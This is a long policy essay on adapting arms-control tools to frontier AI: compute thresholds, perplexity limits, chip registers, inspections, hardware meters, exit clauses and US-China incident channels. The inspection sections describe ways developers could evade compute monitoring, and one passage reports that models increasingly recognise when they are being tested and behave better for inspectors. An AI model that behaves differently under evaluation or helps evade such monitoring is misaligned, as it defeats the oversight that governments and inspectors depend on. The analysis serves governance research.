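The most serious objection to comparing AI governance with the weapons treaties is that governments gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because they did not need them, as when Nixon renounced germ weapons, whereas AI is valuable to both armies and the rest of society. In a post about Dodge and Hochberg (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Hochberg writes that a great power will need independent, cutting-edge AI "for both economic and warfighting reasons" (*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control*). A government that believes this will expect limits on AI to reduce its power and wealth.

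The objection is strong, and Lamberth and Scharre's theory supports it. If arms control succeeds mostly with weapons of little value, frontier AI is a very poor candidate for it.

One objection to explaining the bans by the weapons' low military value is that some states did value them. Armies still saw a use for chemical weapons while diplomats were negotiating the ban, and the Soviet Union valued germ weapons enough to build Biopreparat. People can easily judge a weapon worthless after states have given it up. A Hoover Institution essay credits the chemical weapons ban to a taboo, reinforced by monitoring institutions and near-universal condemnation. But a taboo probably forms more easily around a weapon that few generals would miss, so it does not fully replace low military value as an explanation.

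Nuclear history is better evidence against the objection. The United States and the Soviet Union considered nuclear weapons essential, yet they agreed to limit missiles and to ban one whole class of them. Most other countries accepted inspections of their nuclear industries while continuing to generate electricity. Usefulness seems to be a bigger obstacle to abolition than to limits. An AI Frontiers article argues against nuclear-style controls on the grounds that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. But that gradual rise also means that a country might give up only a little by accepting a modest limit on AI.

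Another reply is that a treaty could restrict particular systems or practices without restricting the underlying technology. The chemical weapons treaty banned the weapons while protecting the chemical industry. The arms treaties of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries regulated exploding bullets, gas and submarines without trying to stop the spread of chemistry or the combustion engine. A later agreement bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but other lasers remain in everyday use.

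This approach has failed when the rule was badly worded or put those who obeyed it at too great a disadvantage. Before the First World War, governments had outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres was technically allowed. Another rule required submarines to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a surfaced submarine. The general purpose criterion avoids the loophole Germany used at Ypres, but states will still break a rule that makes them lose battles.

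A narrow treaty therefore answers the objection best when it restricts AI that helps make chemical or biological weapons. Governments have already renounced those weapons, so they would lose little by requiring safeguards meant to stop AI from helping people build them, though they would lose more if the safeguards also blocked ordinary chemistry and biology. The difficulty is enforcing safeguards on a model that anyone can copy and alter.

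Military AI is a harder case. In the comments on *Lessons for AI Governance*, an online essay about the biological treaty, its writer doubted that anyone could define an "AI weapon" well enough to ban it. A reader replied that a system built to find and destroy targets on its own is a clear example, and no harder to separate from civilian technology than a biological weapon. The reader is probably right that such weapons can be defined, but armies want them much more than they wanted biological weapons.

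Wan, Tefera and colleagues think military AI could easily follow the path of the biological treaty, with a signed ban, voluntary reports and no checks. Such a treaty would not be unusual, since nearly 40% of the 128 arms control agreements they examined in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* had no oversight. They suggest that willing states go ahead without the others, as they did in banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. That treaty attracted 111 signatures, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make those weapons less respectable without binding the armies most likely to use them.

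Narrow rules are also harder to check. Cold War treaties often banned a whole class of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because nobody could easily verify a ban on the nuclear ones alone. Lamberth and Scharre suggest similarly banning all armed small drones, not only those with advanced software. A limit on every large training run would likewise be easier to verify than a ban on military models, but it would also restrict AI for medicine, education and business, so the objection from usefulness would apply in full.

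For frontier AI itself, the best reply is that the technology may be less valuable to its owner than it appears. A state gains nothing from winning a race if it then loses control of what it has built. Dasdan argues that shared restraint could therefore leave every competitor better off, even one that expected to win. Dasdan also notes that some scholars describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the others would too. If so, inspections could help a great deal by giving each side that confidence.

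This reply works only if governments believe in the danger. Vermeer observed in 2024 that nuclear risks seemed concrete after Hiroshima, while accounts of AI catastrophe were less detailed and experts disagreed about them. Dasdan also doubts that competitors will fully weigh the danger when falling behind seems certain to hurt them and disaster is only possible.

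## Could declarations and inspections work for frontier AI?

Governments could apply much of the chemical treaty's system of routine declarations and inspections to frontier AI. They could already require reports on large data centres and training runs, and inspectors could count the chips inside a building. But inspectors have no proven way to measure independently how much computing went into a model, and experts disagree about whether computing is the right thing to limit.

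### Sorting models into tiers

The AI counterpart of the chemical treaty's schedules would be a set of tiers for models. Most proposals for an AI treaty sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training, so regulators can apply the rules in advance. Regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained it, when a thief may already have a copy.

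*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that they set very different thresholds for the training compute at which regulation begins. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would regulate models above 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge above 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues above 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI above 10²⁵. Some proposals add stricter tiers. Under Bilge's draft, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues define their tiers by whether a risk is tolerable, which avoids an arbitrary number but requires someone to judge each model.

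Tiers like these are easy to write into law, and the European Union has already done so with a single threshold. Unlike the strictest chemical schedule, which covers substances with almost no civilian use, the strictest AI tier would cover the largest models, which tend to be the most valuable commercially.

### A training run in numbers

A simple formula gives the compute in a training run:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

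Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a developer achieves in practice. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. Over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, that comes to just over 10²⁵ FLOP. A company with 1,000 of the same chips would need about 300 days to do the same amount of training.

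The table shows how long each company would take to reach the proposed thresholds and those that governments have adopted.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's proposal | 4 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ | Bilge's proposal | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues' proposal | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act; PauseAI's proposal | 29 days | 290 days |
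| 10²⁶ | US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 290 days | 8 years |

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Belfield's figures, so it would have passed the EU threshold but not the American one.

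The lowest proposed threshold is below the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP that Belfield gives for GPT-2, a 2019 model. One chip from the example could perform 10²¹ FLOP in 29 days. No inspectorate could visit everyone who owns such a chip, so a limit that low would need controls on nearly all advanced chips.

The example also shows why a treaty can't rely only on the size of a data centre. The American order had a separate reporting rule for computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which would take 100,000 of the example chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so the order's two thresholds roughly matched for a month-long run. But a company with 10,000 chips, far below the cluster threshold, could still have reached 10²⁶ FLOP by training for most of a year. Governments could cover these longer runs by adding up the compute used in each one, much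 as the chemical treaty adds up a plant's production over a year.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group, calls this an increase in "software efficiency" and tries to separate its effect from the effect of larger training runs.

If software improves at the pace researchers once measured for image recognition, the compute needed for a given result will fall 16-fold in three years. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would then need about 6 × 10²³. The company with 10,000 chips could train it in under two days, and the one with 1,000 chips in 18 days. Both runs would fall far below a threshold still set at 10²⁵.

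Leading developers also use more compute each year. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the amount doubles about every six months, a 64-fold increase in three years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. The same paper cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP for this sort of reason.

Because of these two trends, the threshold in this example would have to fall 16-fold in three years to keep covering the same dangerous capability, but rise 64-fold to keep covering only the leading models. The resulting thresholds would differ by a factor of about a thousand, so negotiators would need to choose between the two goals before they could sensibly revise the number.

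*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which focuses on dangerous capabilities, suggests a way to choose the new threshold. Experts would regularly give models a broad set of tests and lower the threshold when a new model matched an older one's score with less compute. For instance, if the older model had needed 10²⁵ FLOP and the new one 4 × 10²⁴, they might cut the threshold by 60%. The paper recommends a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

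Revising the threshold quickly is harder. Miotti and Wasil want members to review it at least once a year, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think a revision might be necessary every couple of months. Governments took 22 years to amend the chemical schedules, which would be far too slow for either proposal. The EU avoids some of the delay by letting the European Commission change the EU's threshold without a new law. A treaty could similarly put the threshold in an annex and let a technical body update it unless enough members objected within a few weeks. Governments may be reluctant to agree, since a lower threshold could impose duties on their companies that those governments had never voted for.

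### What should the limit measure?

Tests for dangerous capabilities are not yet good enough to replace training compute as the basis for a legal limit on models. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly affect a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous capability. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model failing a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon.

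In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Better models have lower scores. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

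Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that each developer not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

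Perplexity has an advantage over compute as the basis for a limit. A model's score improves whether the developer used more chips or better algorithms, so progress in algorithms does not weaken the limit in the way it weakens a limit on compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who preferred perplexity to compute alone for roughly this reason.

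But the score covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan made this objection for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), though he welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, a 2026 article in The Rupture Brief. thezvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on loss would have captured almost none of the progress in between.

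Kaplan also feared that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. A limit on training compute can also leave out reinforcement learning, because experts disagree about whether to count only pretraining or to include later training and the compute a model uses to answer questions.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because each measures it on its own private code and models divide text into fragments differently. A neutral inspectorate could remove some of these differences by keeping a secret set of test documents and calculating scores per character, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't include one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that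 broke the rules.

A treaty probably shouldn't rely on only one of these measures. Compute is the most useful before training, because an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they will run. Loss gives some warning after pretraining, and capability tests are the most relevant once the model is complete. Using all three would also make it harder for a company to satisfy the rules by improving one number.

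### Declaring chips and data centres

The closest AI counterpart to the chemical treaty's declarations is a register of advanced chips. Belfield proposes one as part of a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each chip would have a unique identity number, and sellers and buyers would record every change of ownership. Auditors would check a random selection of chips, and later chips might have built-in security features.

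A register would let inspectors do a version of the mass balance they use at chemical plants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests inspecting chip factories to count the chips they make. Suppose factory records show that 100,000 chips left the plant, but data centres and dealers can account for only 92,000. The 8,000 missing chips matter because together they could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 36 days. Some might be broken or in storage, but inspectors would know to ask about them.

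A register should work better for chips than for microbes, since chips don't multiply and few factories can make the most advanced ones. Belfield reports that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the controlled goods used in nuclear technology each have six to 59 manufacturers. A register would be less reliable for chips sold before it began and would miss any that a country made secretly.

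Belfield would also use access to chips as a reward for taking part. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. The chemical treaty's trade limits similarly gave exporters a reason to want their governments to join. But chip restrictions would have much less effect on the United States, which has the leading chip designers, or on China if it learns to make comparable chips itself.

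### National authorities and an international agency

The OPCW deals with companies through a national authority in each country, and an AI agency would need something similar. Belfield expects national rules to come first and grow stricter in stages. A company would first have to notify its government before a very large training run. Later it might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need permission to start the run. It would also have to report on its security, large data centres and safety test results.

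Parts of this already exist. EU law sets duties for large models, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The accord includes independent audits, and President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Such a board could be the start of a national authority, but the accord's commitments are voluntary, while a national authority under the chemical treaty is backed by law.

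All these arrangements currently rely on companies to report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical way to check the figures or detect a run that a company had not reported. In this respect, the arrangements are closer to the biological treaty's annual reports than to the chemical treaty's inspections.

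Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI as well as monitor compliance. Belfield would build it up from the existing network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes would start by testing frontier models together and agreeing on safeguards, and trial inspections of data centres would come last. Scholefield and colleagues would give such a network the authority to pause a model's development if its risks were unacceptable, a power the OPCW does not have over chemical plants.

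Using existing institutes would save years of recruitment and negotiation. But each institute belongs to a government, and China is unlikely to accept an American institute's assurance about an American company, or the reverse. Inspectors who work for a separate organisation would be easier to trust.

Negotiators would also have to decide who controls the agency. The OPCW divides the seats on its council among the world's regions. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, as Wasil and colleagues describe in their study of five security agreements. The AI powers would probably insist on a similar arrangement. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*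 (2026). Inspectors would therefore do most of their work in these two countries, which might also pay most of the agency's budget and could cripple it by withholding the money.

### What routine inspectors could check

Wasil, Reed and colleagues describe three kinds of on-site inspection. At a data centre, inspectors would count the chips, check that nobody had tampered with them and compare the site with its declaration. At a chip factory, they would verify production totals and check whether new chips had any security features that the treaty required. At an AI company, they would interview staff, read documents and training records, and possibly review code.

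The first two kinds are the most like inspecting a chemical plant, and inspectors could probably begin trials soon. They could easily find an undeclared hall of chips inside a declared site. Establishing what the chips have been doing is much harder. Inspectors can check a chemical plant's records against its invoices, waste and residues, but a data centre that has finished an illegal training run looks like any other. Wasil, Reed and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity.

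*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the readiness of 20 technical methods in April 2026. Five of them would help inspectors monitor training:

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | Miss private data centres and work spread across several providers |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Usable now if the provider cooperates | Little testing against deliberate disguise |
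| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Can't by itself tell AI training from a climate simulation |
| Know-your-customer checks on buyers of computing | Near-term | Customers can divide their work among providers |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research | No working prototype |

In one set of experiments on ten kinds of model, the recognition software correctly identified AI training 95% of the time. That is impressive, but nobody in the experiments was trying to fool the software, and inspectorates exist largely to deal with people who try to deceive them.

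Built-in meters would be the most valuable of the five methods for a treaty. One design would scatter small security blocks across a chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could probably interfere with them.

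The delay is a bigger obstacle than the cost. According to an estimate in the same paper, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters and another four years to put them into enough data centres. If the work had started in April 2026, inspectors could have started relying on the meters sometime between late 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips without meters. Governments that might want a treaty later therefore have a reason to pay for the research before they agree on one.

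The paper recommends that the meters reveal tampering, but they would not have to be unbreakable. IAEA inspectors apply the same standard to the seals they leave on nuclear equipment. A government that broke a seal would have to explain why, even if the inspectors could not tell what it had done.

### Managed access to code and weights

A company's most valuable secret is usually its model's weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Companies also want to protect their training methods, which a competitor could learn from code or internal documents.

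Managed access still applies, because inspectors rarely need to see everything. They could test a model on the company's own computers without taking a copy. Belfield describes another method, in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't solve the puzzle in time, the auditor learns that it is in use but not what it is doing. The chip may be busy with an undeclared training run, but it might also be serving ordinary customers, so a late solution would only be a reason to investigate.

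Some checks require access to sensitive material. Tests for a hidden capability may require experts to retrain the model slightly, and Belfield accepts that independent testers might need the weights themselves. For these cases, a treaty could borrow an arrangement from nuclear arms control. Under the 1991 START treaty, American and Soviet inspectors stayed around the clock at certain missile factories in each other's country and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Kaplan has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, according to The Rupture Brief. Evaluators permanently based there could examine secret material without taking it away.

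Each inspector would still be another person who might leak or steal something. This is a serious objection, though the companies' own security is part of the same problem. Belfield reported in 2024 that no leading developer met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. A treaty could require better security and have inspectors check it. Governments would have to judge whether the remaining risk of a leak was worse than not knowing what their rivals were training. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more openness as they come to see AI as riskier.

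### Hidden training and copied models

Routine inspections reach only declared sites. To find undeclared ones, governments would start with the methods they already use to watch one another. Large data centres give off heat that satellites can detect, use a lot of electricity, and require imported equipment and large payments to build. Wasil, Reed and colleagues examine each of these signs and conclude that a determined government could hide any one of them to some extent. Hiding all of them together would be harder.

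Employees may be a better source of information, as defectors were for Biopreparat. Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest rewards and legal protection for people who report violations. They cite an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. A secret military project could guard against leaks by employing very few people and watching them closely, so the treaty might also let inspectors regularly interview staff in person.

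Once governments had evidence, they would need the right to demand a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. The chemical treaty gives an accused state up to five days to let inspectors in. That would be soon enough to find hardware, since nobody could easily remove 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment in that time without being seen by satellite, but staff could delete the records of a training run in minutes. An AI treaty would therefore need faster access, or chips with logs that owners could not erase without detection. It should also let the agency open investigations itself, since governments have been unwilling to request challenge inspections under the chemical treaty.

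A developer might also spread its training across many sites that are each too small to require declaration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this among the main threats to controls on compute, and notes that recognition software becomes less accurate when several providers share the work. The sites must exchange large amounts of data, but better methods may reduce this burden. A chip register would help because it counts chips wherever they are, and customer checks would help if cloud companies could compare their records.

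These measures do little about models that people have already copied or downloaded. Developers can also stay under a compute threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation that can make the small model highly capable. A treaty could partly close that gap by counting the original model's compute towards the total for any model derived from it, at least when a company did the work openly.

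Inspections come too late once a model has been copied, so protection has to come from securing models against theft and deciding which ones to publish. Inspectors could still check compliance with limits on training. If the most dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest new models, these limits would delay when such models could leak. The delay would be shorter if other developers caught up quickly, and it would help little if nobody used the time to prepare.

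### Scientific advice

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, is a rough counterpart to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and include scientists from the United States, China and Russia. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. It published a preliminary report in July 2026 and planned to update it with shorter briefs during the year.

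Several findings in the panel's report suggest that inspections would be difficult. It says that methods for evaluating models are underdeveloped and that institutions able to assess risks independently are still "embryonic". Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so an inspector might see better behaviour than users do. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

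The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments want evidence before they make a costly decision, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. One study it cites found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as long between a treaty body's yearly meetings.

The UN panel could give negotiators a common account of the facts, which would help if American and Chinese officials distrusted each other's experts. But it has less influence on policy than the OPCW's board, which can recommend specific changes to a treaty's schedules. The panel has no treaty to advise on, and its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. If governments negotiated compute thresholds, they would need to change that mandate or appoint another group to recommend the numbers.

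### How would an agreement end?

The two weapons treaties have no end date, because nobody expects nerve gas or weaponised anthrax to become acceptable. Limits on frontier AI, by contrast, would hold back medicine, science and business, and most people who propose them expect to relax them once developers can make powerful models safely. A government might refuse to sign if it could not see how the limits would end.

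Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment. None set out specific conditions under which the parties would declare the job done and end the treaty entirely. They mostly dealt with a country that wanted to leave early. Finke therefore considers what conditions could justify raising a limit on training compute:

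- A **fixed time limit** is simple to verify, but the danger may be just as great when it expires, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race.
- A period **without serious AI incidents** is easy to observe but says little about more powerful models, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident deliberately.
- **Progress in safety research** is the most relevant condition and the hardest to define. A council of experts could judge it, though governments may not accept the council's verdict.
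- A **single global project** to develop AI could replace competing companies, but it would need exceptional cooperation and might become more powerful than some of its members.

Finke recommends starting the limits now and settling the conditions for relaxing them later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The members would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the limits by two years or let them expire.

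The approach resembles the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised to study the problem before they accepted binding cuts. But Finke puts binding limits before study, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

Members could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, compared with three months under the biological treaty and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Finke bases the four-month figure on the risk that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match its members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider finished building. A country that gave notice would still be bound during the four months, but a limit on training would not stop it from building data centres in that time and starting a large run on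 the day it left.

Earlier withdrawals give some reason for caution. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, though many members still do not recognise its withdrawal. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country capable of developing frontier AI had joined. That may be asking too much, because the countries with the most to lose from the limits, whose membership matters most, are unlikely to sign a treaty they cannot leave.

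The five-year term has a similar weakness. The limits lapse unless members agree to continue them, so a government that wanted to resume unrestricted training would only have to keep rejecting the proposed conditions and refuse an extension. Negotiators could instead make the limits continue until members agreed to relax them, but then a government that was behind in AI could keep its rivals restricted indefinitely.

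## What could confidence-building measures do for AI?

Confidence-building measures could let governments warn one another of AI accidents, describe their largest AI projects and test models together, without first agreeing on a treaty. They could not prove that anyone was telling the truth. The most important one so far is a channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026, though neither government has publicly explained how it will work. A yearly AI report modelled on the forms used under the Biological Weapons Convention would be easy to start, but outsiders could check only parts of it.

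Fujimoto and Benz point to confidence-building measures as an alternative to arms control for now. They think it may be too early for arms control because countries are still working out what they want from AI.

### Rules for armed forces

*AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, deals with military AI. Its most developed idea is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Armed forces would agree on how their drones and unmanned ships should behave when they meet. They would also tell one another about deployments in disputed areas and consult after an incident.

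Suppose an unmanned patrol boat meets a foreign warship in disputed waters. A human captain can follow a vague order to defend the country's claims without starting a war, but the boat follows its software, which the warship's crew cannot read. An agreement might require the boat to keep a fixed distance and fire only if fired on first. The crew could see whether the boat complied, so a rule about behaviour avoids much of the difficulty of inspecting code.

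Such rules last only while neither side gains much by breaking them. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals. But a government could mark its vehicles falsely, and a crew that trusted a signal and misunderstood it might be worse off than a crew with no signal.

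CNAS proposes that countries let only people decide to launch nuclear weapons and that they keep those weapons off unmanned bombers and submarines. Most nuclear powers would give up little by making the first promise. The exception might be a government that fears a first strike will kill its leaders and wants to retaliate automatically, as the Soviet Union reportedly did when it built a partly automatic system called Perimeter.

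Armies could also publish how they test AI systems without publishing the results. A rival might learn from these methods and field more reliable weapons, so governments would have to decide whether they worry more about a rival's weapons causing accidents or about those weapons working well.

Work on confidence-building measures for AI is still at an early stage. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether an incidents agreement was feasible. After a workshop for the project, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building for autonomous systems than in all the years before.

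### Hotlines and incident reports

In 2023 OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for general-purpose models, with participants from companies, universities and government. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), cover crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, labels that show where content came from, joint exercises, and shared datasets and tests.

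A hotline would help a government find out whether a person or a machine was responsible for an apparent attack. American and Soviet leaders set one up in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary.

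Incident sharing is less urgent and covers near misses as well as disasters, as in aviation. The workshop left open basic questions such as what counts as an incident, why anyone would report one, and how to ensure reports are accurate without exposing company secrets or users' data. Participants distinguished between a model showing a dangerous new ability and people misusing a model on a large scale. A government might report misuse by criminals fairly readily, but reporting a new ability could reveal to a rival how far its companies have progressed.

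#### The United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were mismatched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, with the United States sending technical experts and China sending political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) described the results as modest. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

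More than two years then passed without official AI talks (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume them. On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York but kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held the new dialogue's first meeting as part of their trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

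After a summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced that they would create a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The announcements left a lot open. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text called it AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). That difference is probably harmless, but harder ones remain. Before the talks, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model", as reported in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in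 September*.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in control of them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month, and it is unclear whether it took place. So the known results of these contacts are one statement about nuclear weapons and an agreement to build a warning channel.

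Either government might also fail to use the channel when it mattered. Warning the other that one of its own models had got out of control would be embarrassing and might reveal a secret capability. A government would have the strongest reason to send a warning if the incident was about to affect the other country and could look deliberate. A Tsinghua University scholar whose views appear in the newsletter aisafetychina worries that a malfunction could look like an attack. She thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and recommends narrower steps, such as practising scenarios and agreeing on terms. A few exercises would probably do more than another joint statement to settle what deserves an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

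AI companies hold most of the information about how their models behave and fail, and governments can only share what they know. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London research institute Chatham House, therefore recommends emergency channels between AI companies and their own governments as well as back-channels between governments. Without a channel to the company, the US government might learn of an accident at an American company from the news and be unable to tell the Chinese government any sooner.

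### System cards and joint testing

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, limitations and safety test results. Several leading companies now publish one with each major model. It is AI's closest equivalent to a declaration under the chemical treaty, because it puts claims about a particular product on record. But the developer largely decides what goes into a system card, whereas the treaty specifies what a declaration must contain.

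Shoker and colleagues say outsiders have trouble checking the cards' claims because the cards often describe a base model, before its final safety training, whereas the public usually gets only the finished version. A tester who cannot reproduce a result may be testing a different model. In an international dispute, a government might also want to exaggerate its models' abilities or play them down.

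Timing is another weakness. Companies normally publish cards when they release models, so a model that a company uses only internally may have no card, even if it is the most capable one in the world. A government worried about what a rival's laboratories are building would learn about such a model late.

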